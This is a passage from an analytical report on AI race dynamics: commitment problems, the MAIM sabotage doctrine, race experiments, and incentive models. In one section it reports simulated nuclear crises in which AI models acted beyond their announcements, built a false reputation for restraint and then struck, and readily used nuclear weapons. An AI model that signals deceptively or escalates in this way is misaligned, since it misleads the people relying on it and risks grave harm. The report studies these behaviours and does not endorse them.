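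Kokotajlo isn't sure that commitment races are a serious problem, and his argument that they could be is weaker for today's companies and governments than for future AI systems. A company usually needs months to make a binding commitment, and its lawyers can often find a way out. It also meets the same rivals repeatedly, so a reputation for bullying, or for surrendering to bullies, can last for years.

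### Commitments that respond to the other side's commitment

North's contract fixes what North will do, regardless of South. A commitment can instead depend on what the other side has committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, noted in April 2026 that AI systems able to bind themselves could use such commitments to cooperate, or could lock themselves into incompatible demands.

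Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave a precise account of the cooperative case. Each player submits a computer program that will choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Because a program is a file as well as a set of instructions, one program can compare another with itself. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

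In the earlier game about a costly technique, both companies adopt it if they play only once, and net $6 billion each, although each would net $9 billion if both declined. A company that adopts alone nets $13 billion and its rival $4 billion. Now suppose each company submits this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, decline. Otherwise, adopt.*

The two texts match, so both programs decline and each company gets $9 billion. If South submits anything else, the texts no longer match and North's program adopts. South can then get at most $6 billion, so it has no reason to change. Neither company has to trust the other or meet it again. Unlike in a repeated game, the response to a breach comes in the same round.

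Tennenholtz proves more generally that any combination of payoffs the players could produce by choosing their actions, possibly at random, is an equilibrium outcome of the program game if it gives each player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it, however well it responds. In this game it is $6 billion, because a company whose rival adopts can still get that much by adopting too. With more than two players, the programs respond to a player that deviates alone by holding it to its threat point.

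The theorem also allows unfair results. Suppose a different program makes North adopt half the time and South always decline, and makes each company adopt if the other's text doesn't match. North would average $11 billion and South $6.5 billion. South would still do worse by refusing, so this is an equilibrium too. So is the original result, in which both programs adopt. Readable programs make cooperation possible, but they don't determine which deal the players will choose, and the players could end up in a commitment race over that choice.

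Requiring an exact match is also fragile, because one extra space in South's program would make North's adopt even if both programs gave the same instructions. A more flexible program could work out what the other would do and copy it, but two such programs could run forever because each program's result depends on the other's. They need a stopping rule, such as occasionally declining without checking.

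Companies and governments can't easily satisfy the conditions of Tennenholtz's model. They have no complete text that determines their decisions. Even if North published one, South couldn't be sure that North's managers would follow it, or that they had no second set of instructions. North could also rewrite the text after reading South's. A company's published safety policy has the same weakness if the company can revise it at any time. The model also requires that each company do what its program decides. If the program's output is not to train but an engineer at North starts the training run, South will have cooperated without North doing the same.

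AI agents that negotiate on behalf of companies come closer to meeting these conditions, because an inspector could in principle check an agent's instructions and confirm that it is running them. This might work for automated trades between companies. But verifying a company's promise not to develop a more powerful system would still require observing everything the company does outside the agent.

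### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

States have particular trouble committing to future restraint. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that this can cause wars even between rational states that know everything about each other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) restates and extends his argument. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one is about to become much stronger and can't bind itself to honour that division later.

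Suppose North and South share benefits worth $100 billion a year, and each values next year's dollar at 90 cents. The stream of benefits is then worth $1,000 billion today. A war would permanently destroy 20% of it and give the rest to the winner. North would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but South is about to make a breakthrough that will cut North's chance to 30% from next year on.

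If North attacks now, it gets 0.7 × $800 billion = $560 billion on average. If it waits, South will be strong enough next year to expect 0.7 × $80 billion = $56 billion a year from a war, so South will accept no less. That leaves North at most $44 billion a year. Even if South hands over the entire $100 billion this year to keep the peace, waiting is worth only 100 + 0.9 × 440 = $496 billion to North, so North attacks now.

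Both sides would have done better with a deal in which South gave North $60 billion every year and kept $40 billion. North would have $600 billion in total and South $400 billion, whereas South gets only $240 billion on average from a war this year. But once South has made its breakthrough, it could get $560 billion by fighting, so it would demand more than the agreed $40 billion a year. Better prediction wouldn't prevent the war, because North knows this in advance and neither side has misjudged the other.

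North would attack only if the change were both large and sudden. If North's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, waiting could be worth up to $640 billion and North would have no reason to attack. North would also wait if its chance fell to 30% gradually, by ten percentage points a year. South would agree to receive nothing for four years because its position was improving, so waiting could be worth up to $633 billion to North. In AI, recursive self-improvement that gave one country a decisive lead within months would therefore be more likely to provoke an attack than steady progress towards the same lead.

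Powell shows that an advantage in striking first creates a similar problem, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war destroys 20% of the benefits, no division of them leaves both sides willing to wait when striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points and being struck first lowers it by the same amount.

Suppose instead that North only suspects that South is secretly working on the breakthrough, and that North normally gets 70% of the benefits and South 30%. Peace is worth $700 billion to North if the suspicion is wrong and $466 billion if it is right. Attacking is worth $560 billion, so North attacks once it is about 60% sure, and it might do so when South has no secret project. If war destroyed only 10% of the benefits, North would attack when it was just 24% sure.

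In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) model a power shift that comes from a state's own decision to invest in weapons. When rivals can see the investment, the state expects them to attack if it invests, so it doesn't, and peace holds. When they can't see it, the state may be tempted to present them with a finished weapon. Rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

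In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states prevent such a shift in power by threatening a limited attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate its rivals, the rivals would sabotage the project. The threatened measures escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.

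The most clearly described trigger in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is an "intelligence recursion", defined as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research by people who use AI tools. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to discuss and refine other triggers over time.

The threat is supposed to work because of the same commitment problem Powell describes. A state about to gain sole control of superintelligence can't reassure its rivals by promising to use it peacefully, so they would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. Katzke and Futerman also pointed out this danger. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to spend a fortune on the project and may accept inspections instead.

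Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that could survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

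The threat of sabotage may not deter a state unless the sabotage is very likely to work. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and the project costs 5 whether or not it succeeds. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, trying is worth 100(1 − s) − 5. The threat therefore deters the state only if s is above 95%. If sabotage works 80% of the time, trying is still worth 15, and rivals would have to add a punishment that outweighs that gain. The state would be easier to deter if it also feared losing control of the system, because superintelligence would then be worth less to it.

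*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project from sabotage uses up resources, and that threats aimed at the most dangerous methods would push states towards safer ones. If a state ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn about its intentions. This is more modest than claiming that MAIM would stop the race, since a slower or safer race would also count as a success.

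### What the critics say

Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but AI research becomes automated gradually, so it is unclear when a rival has crossed the threshold for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could advance in steps too small to justify one. David Abecassis adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and that later modifications can give a finished model new abilities. Recursive self-improvement might also happen too fast for anyone to respond.

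Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threshold can deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. But an attack on a power grid is a distinct event. If the automated share of research rises gradually from 60% to 70%, a rival may never find a moment when the case for sabotage is much stronger than it was the month before.

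*Detection.* *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a regime of this kind is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies to spy on rival projects anyway, and want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't detect. To get inspections, it might first have to threaten other targets, which would look like blackmail. Debs and Monteiro's model supports both positions, because threats keep the peace when investment is visible but can cause attacks on mere suspicion when it is not.

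*Escalation.* The American nuclear policy that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a successful threat can also deter a saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney observe that China might risk a nuclear response if it attacked American data centres, and might decide that American dominance was the smaller danger. They outline an alternative in which the United States commits to massive retaliation and hides its progress. If China had also committed to sabotage, neither country could back down. According to *Against racing to AGI*, MAIM would become especially unstable if AI projects became hard to disrupt by covert means or cyberattack, because only the threat of missiles would remain.

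Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself, since states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone proposes a doctrine for it. They think a ladder of limited responses, together with regular communication, would be safer than improvised attacks. Their argument is a fair answer to people who blame MAIM for creating the danger, but it doesn't show that governments would stop at the lower steps of the ladder if those steps failed.

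A state could limit the damage from sabotage by spreading its training runs over many sites, putting some underground or rebuilding whatever it loses. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily, and that owners who diverted money and time to protecting them would fall behind. This argument holds only while the best systems need such large sites. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states which value mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their computing power concentrated.

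Abecassis would set the threshold earlier, at things that are easier to count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This would make monitoring more practical, but states would also have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Fearon doubts that superintelligence would bring dominance. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that no government could be confident of destroying a well-prepared rival's entire nuclear arsenal in one strike, since it couldn't test the plan and the rival could use decoys or move its weapons. If he is right, falling behind in AI is less dangerous than MAIM assumes, and the case for sabotage is weaker. Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that a state might attack anyway if its leaders merely believed that a rival was close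 to such a capability.

The volume also contains a disagreement about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is a long period when nobody knows how advanced anyone is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and countries cut corners. In Powell's model, where everyone knows the balance of power, a slower shift in that balance is easier to settle peacefully. Kreps's argument applies when the uncertainty is more dangerous than the shift.

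Some strategists at RAND would rather make sabotage less effective. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, under which states should not protect their projects so heavily that rivals feel threatened. Protecting data centres leaves less to gain from attacking them, which helps if the main danger is a mistaken attack. But it also removes rivals' means of stopping a state from reaching superintelligence first, which is a problem if that is the main danger.

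### Which techniques cancel out

In a contest for rank, sabotage by both sides mostly cancels out. If North halves the effect of South's spending in the Tullock contest, North's odds change exactly as if it had doubled the effect of its own spending. If South does the same to North, the odds return to even, but both have paid for the sabotage. The table compares this with the other techniques, using the payoffs from the earlier examples in billions of dollars. Sabotage costs each side that uses it $3 billion.

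| Technique | Neither side has it | Only North has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging the rival | 9, 9 | 13, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Signing a binding contract in chicken | 2, 2 | 5, 1 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Submitting a program that reads the other's | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 9, 9 |

Sabotage and binding contracts both help a company when only it can use them, but hurt everyone once they spread. Binding contracts make a collision more likely, while sabotage wastes money without changing the odds. Conditional programs have the opposite pattern. North gains nothing from being the only company able to write one, because if South can only submit "adopt" or "decline", South knows that North does best to adopt in either case.

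The figures for sabotage leave out any shared danger. If slowing both sides also gave safety research time to catch up, both might be better off, even counting the damage. They would gain more if the threat alone slowed them, which is what MAIM aims for. But if sabotage led to war, both could lose far more than the $3 billion in the table.

A binding promise can help both sides when it limits the player that makes it. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't reassure its rival by giving up some of its future strength, as states have done by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. In the preventive-war example, North has no reason to attack if South caps its future chance of winning at 61% instead of letting it rise to 70%. South could then collect about $439 billion in total, compared with $240 billion from a war. For AI, the equivalent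 might be a limit on computing power that South could not secretly remove. North would need to be able to check the limit before South's breakthrough.

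## How people, AI models and AI developers behave in races

Threats and promises work only if rivals respond to them as the theory predicts. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by having people and AI models play simplified races and crises. AI companies' promises and releases are also public, though it is harder to tell what caused them.

### When companies copy whatever succeeds

The race experiments grew out of an evolutionary game theory model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Players in this model tend to copy whoever earns more instead of working out a best response. With the paper's usual settings, a player has a 73% chance of copying someone who earned 10 more and a 27% chance of copying someone who earned 10 less.

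In one model of the AI race, two companies must complete a fixed number of development rounds to win a prize, and each earns a little in every round. A company can follow safety precautions, or skip them and move s times as fast. If it always skips them, a setback wipes out its own earnings with probability p.

Suppose the finish is near, so the prize matters far more than the small earnings along the way. The prize is worth 100 per round of a safe race, an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one (s = 1.5), and an unsafe company has a 60% chance of losing the prize (p = 60%). Two safe companies finish together and get 50 per round each. If only one company is unsafe, it finishes in two thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 per round. It keeps the prize 40% of the time, so it averages 60 per round, and its rival gets almost nothing. If both are unsafe, they average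 30 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both do better if both are safe.

Suppose half of all companies are safe and half unsafe, and they meet at random. Safe companies average 25 and unsafe ones 45, so unsafe development spreads. In general, when p is above 1 − 1/s, two companies do better if both are safe, but copying favours safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

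| Chance of a setback | Better for both companies | What copying favours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only up to about 67%, and a stag hunt from there to 78%. Unsafe development still spreads, because a safe company that meets an unsafe one loses everything.

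Han and colleagues found that the middle range widens as more companies compete. By the same calculation, its upper end rises from 78% with two companies to 94% with five, because one unsafe company is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

Another strategy starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. It makes little difference when the finish is near, because an unsafe company gains a lead in the first round and a rival that then matches its speed never catches up. Retaliation works better in a long race, where the earnings in each round matter more than the prize.

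Han and colleagues found that companies in a long race could be too careful. In their main example, two safe companies earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each if they avoid a setback and detection. Unsafe development therefore pays better for both whenever p is below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare by the companies' average payoff, and a government that also counted harm to customers and bystanders would encourage less risk.

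### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this race online. Each participant ran a company that competed against one other participant's. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

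The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe moves also earned 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. The risk fell on each player individually and applied only to winners, including those who tied. A winner who had made only unsafe moves had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Making unsafe moves half the time halved that risk.

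The table shows what a player would earn on average in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Two players who both take risks throughout do very badly at the higher levels of danger. But a single unsafe move is enough to break a tie, and its payoff is almost as high at a danger level of 90% as at 10%, so a player thinking mainly about getting slightly ahead would hardly notice the difference.

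The experiment had 340 people who finished it. After the first round, they chose the unsafe move 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. Neither result matched what Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data, which was that people would be safer at the higher maximum risk and that their attitude to risk would influence how often they made unsafe moves.

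Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe moves 64% of the time. The gap of about eight percentage points is roughly a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. However, 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. When they controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

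The researchers then looked for other patterns in the same data. Exploratory analysis like this is useful for finding ideas to test, but the patterns it finds are more likely to be due to chance.

People's clearest tendency was to respond to their rival's last move. If a player who had just moved safely had a 50% chance of making an unsafe move next when the rival had also been safe, that chance would rise to about 65% when the rival had been unsafe. This resembles the conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' model, although people followed it only loosely.

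The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind would raise the same player's chance of an unsafe move from 50% to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis excluded each player's opening move. In a simpler analysis that ignored how position and recent moves interact, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, perhaps partly because unsafe moves had put them ahead.

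The rules also gave players who were behind a reason besides fear of losing to make unsafe moves. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could make unsafe moves for the rest of the race and collect an extra 1.4 units each time at no risk. In a real race, a company in second place could also cause an accident. So although the experiment fits the theory that those who are behind take risks, it doesn't show that they would do so if they faced the same danger as leaders.

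Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model that adds a strategy of opening with an unsafe move and then copying the rival. When players strongly tend to copy success, the model predicts unsafe moves about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. It came close to the human results only when copying was so weak that a player would imitate someone who had earned 50 units more just 62% of the time. People in this race were far less sensitive to the danger than model players who reliably copy success.

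### AI models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to seven AI models, each playing against a copy of itself. The study compared 60 records of play from each model with the records of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
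| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but people's play varied widely. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven. Both Claude models fell almost entirely into two patterns, each of which began with safe moves from both sides. A simple program for identifying who had produced a record was correct 97% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 33% of the time for people, because people's play overlapped with that of several models.

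The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash made only unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 10%, and still made them 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves at 10% and almost never did at 90%.

Opus 5's choices at those two levels come close to the best result for the pair. In a nine-round race, two players average 61 units each if they always play unsafe at 10%, and 59 each if they always play safe at 90%. People at 90% lost much of that potential gain by competing with each other. But Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, which could be expected to make the same choices. A rival could have taken the whole prize with one unsafe move, and self-play doesn't show how Opus 5 would have responded.

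For both people and Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move was the best predictor of what they would do next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was. A company that learned to anticipate one AI model could therefore misjudge another that looked about as cautious on average.

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of two OpenAI models.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
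|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Under Han and colleagues' model, unsafe development should become more common as competitors join, but it doesn't rise steadily in either row. This is an imperfect test, because the payments per round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

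In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, as the theory about falling behind would predict. The order reversed when the researchers told it that its chief executive liked taking risks, with unsafe moves 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the most reckless copies had taken the lead by making unsafe moves, so being in the lead may not have caused their behaviour. Position made little difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves.

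The description of the executive mattered much more than position. Across the models tested this way, changing it from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. A company that lets an AI model plan its strategy could therefore make the model cautious or reckless with one sentence of instructions, perhaps without intending to. Human participants' taste for gambling, by contrast, had almost no connection with how they raced.

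It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Presenting the same game through a different story changed its share of unsafe moves by as much as 34 percentage points. Larger models may understand the game much better, but Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for them. The researchers call their findings exploratory and warn against treating a "safe" move in the game as evidence that a model is safe in general.

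### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

A race between companies does not involve threats of force, which are central to proposals for deterrence between states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

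On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced its own and then chose what to do, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was unintended.

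The models were good at some skills that the theory treats as advantages. They built reputations, commented on each other's habits and often predicted the next move fairly well. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels of escalation, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust to it.

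The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 each won three games against the other. Claude's wins all came in games without a deadline and GPT-5.2's in games with one, so each model had a large advantage in one kind of crisis even though their overall records were equal.

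GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint when the crisis had no fixed end, and its opponents learned that they could exploit this. But it escalated sharply when it was about to lose at a deadline. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for doing less than it threatened, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19. Gemini, relying on that reputation, had predicted a conventional attack. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but just before the attack it still predicted only a threat.

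A known end also weakens the threat of retaliation in the repeated games described earlier. If AI companies believed one of them was about to reach a finish line, their past restraint might be a poor guide to what they would do next. But Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the less powerful kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing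 badly.

Credibility didn't prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level on the fourth turn and their game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible but played for all 40 turns. One game per model can't establish a general rule, but the Claude game shows that credible threats can coexist with rapid escalation.

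These results are a warning to anyone who expects a ladder of limited threats to keep a crisis under control, as supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction do. They are weaker evidence of how governments would behave, because the models had been told to play leaders in a contest that someone would win, and nobody died when they used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

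The models' choices may also depend on details of the test. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every simulation in English. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. Other researchers have found that rewording a crisis, or running it again, can change what a model decides. Twenty-one games are too few to average out that much variation.

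### What AI developers promise and what they do

Nobody can rerun the AI race to see what a company would have done if its rival had behaved differently. A company's promises show what it wants others to expect. Its decisions to release something or hold it back are better evidence of its priorities, but the same decision can have several causes.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out safeguards for its most capable models. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

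This resembles the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival, which people in Domingos and Han's experiment loosely followed. It could discourage a rival that hoped to profit from OpenAI's caution. But the clause describes only what OpenAI may do, so it commits the company to very little. It also depends on OpenAI's judgement of another company's safeguards. Suppose two companies had the same policy, and each release carried a 5% chance that one would wrongly conclude the other had become careless. The chance of at least one such mistake over ten releases would be about 40%, and each company might then cite the other's response as a reason to loosen its own safeguards.

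In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI, a competing AI developer, that July.

By Epoch AI's scores, no model overtook GPT-4 for almost a year, probably because catching up with OpenAI was hard and not because the other companies had decided to wait. Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini. The companies' refusal to pause fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits a stag hunt in which nobody expects the others to stop.

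The same ambiguity applies to what Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said in January 2026 about pausing if every competitor did. Their companies released competing models within days of each other that November, which is consistent with what they said because the condition had not been met. We therefore can't tell from their statements whether either company would keep to a joint pause.

Release dates can make rivals look more responsive than they are. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 set its record. That is far too little time to develop a new leading model, so OpenAI can at most have brought forward the launch of one that was nearly ready. Both companies may have been following schedules they had set months earlier. To show that a rival's release caused a company to cut its testing, an observer would need to know the company's original schedule and which tests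 it skipped.

Price cuts are a somewhat clearer case of matching. OpenAI cut its prices in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models in September. A model of commercial rivalry would predict this sequence, but both companies might have cut prices anyway because AI models were getting cheaper to run.

OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. This lowers the risk that criminals will use the model, but it may also protect OpenAI from blame and appeal to the customers who are allowed to buy it. Z.ai lets anyone download GLM 5.3, which can also build working attacks on Firefox, though Z.ai may not have been responding to OpenAI. Either way, an attacker can use whichever capable model is easiest to get, so one company's restraint protects the public only to the extent that its competitors' models are less capable or equally hard to misuse.

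## Rules and agreements that change the incentives

A company that slows down alone falls behind, while its rivals keep adding to the danger. Governments and companies can change these incentives by reducing the reward for finishing first, making each developer bear more of the harm it causes, or removing the risk of being the only one to slow down. A common rule, which binds every competitor to the same limit on development at once, removes that risk directly.

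### Separating the prize from the shared harm

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies these incentives in a model of three equal companies. They start with an AI system that can automate the engineering of other AI systems and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

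The danger rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, one company wins a prize equal to half the industry's value, and a company is more likely to win if it finishes early. A company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

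Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) if all three companies delay by one month. A company that delays alone reduces the hazard by only V/3, because it causes a third of the danger. It also loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. These losses total 2.75%, so it accepts the delay only if V is at least 8.25%. If a common rule delays all three, their chances of winning don't change, and the delay is worthwhile whenever V is above 0.25%.

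In general, a racing company accepts another month of delay if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. V is larger when companies move fast, so they slow down until V falls to this threshold. The table shows where they end up if either incentive to race disappears, or both do. The 37 months in the third row comes from applying Gan's formula for the finishing date.

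| Situation | Threshold for V | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Finishing early doesn't improve the odds of the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

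A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of that drop that comes from removing the contest for the prize depends on the order of the changes. If the contest is removed first, the chance falls by 63 points, or 91% of the total, and making each company count all the danger it creates lowers it by only 6 more. If companies have to count that danger first, the chance falls by 42 points, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by the other 27, or 39% of the total.

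The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm it causes gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning. The contest therefore raises that company's threshold by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for a company that counts all the harm. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so shared harm becomes the larger cause.

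### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes the 18-month and 75% assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and he chooses the value of κ that produces this result, without using data on real companies. The racing row of the table therefore describes the scenario, and the other rows show what the model implies if the scenario is right.

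No value of κ works for some scenarios. If a full-speed race would take less than about 13 months, companies spend so little time at each level of capability that slowing down adds a lot of exposure to dangerous systems. Delay is then worth too little for any company to do best by spending only half on capability research. No value works either if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Companies would then spend more than half on capability research even without a prize, so the contest isn't needed to explain their speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though the researchers weren't asked to assume such a fast takeoff.

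The prize could still encourage speed despite these failures. When Gan keeps κ at its original value and shortens the full-speed race to 12 months, companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows.

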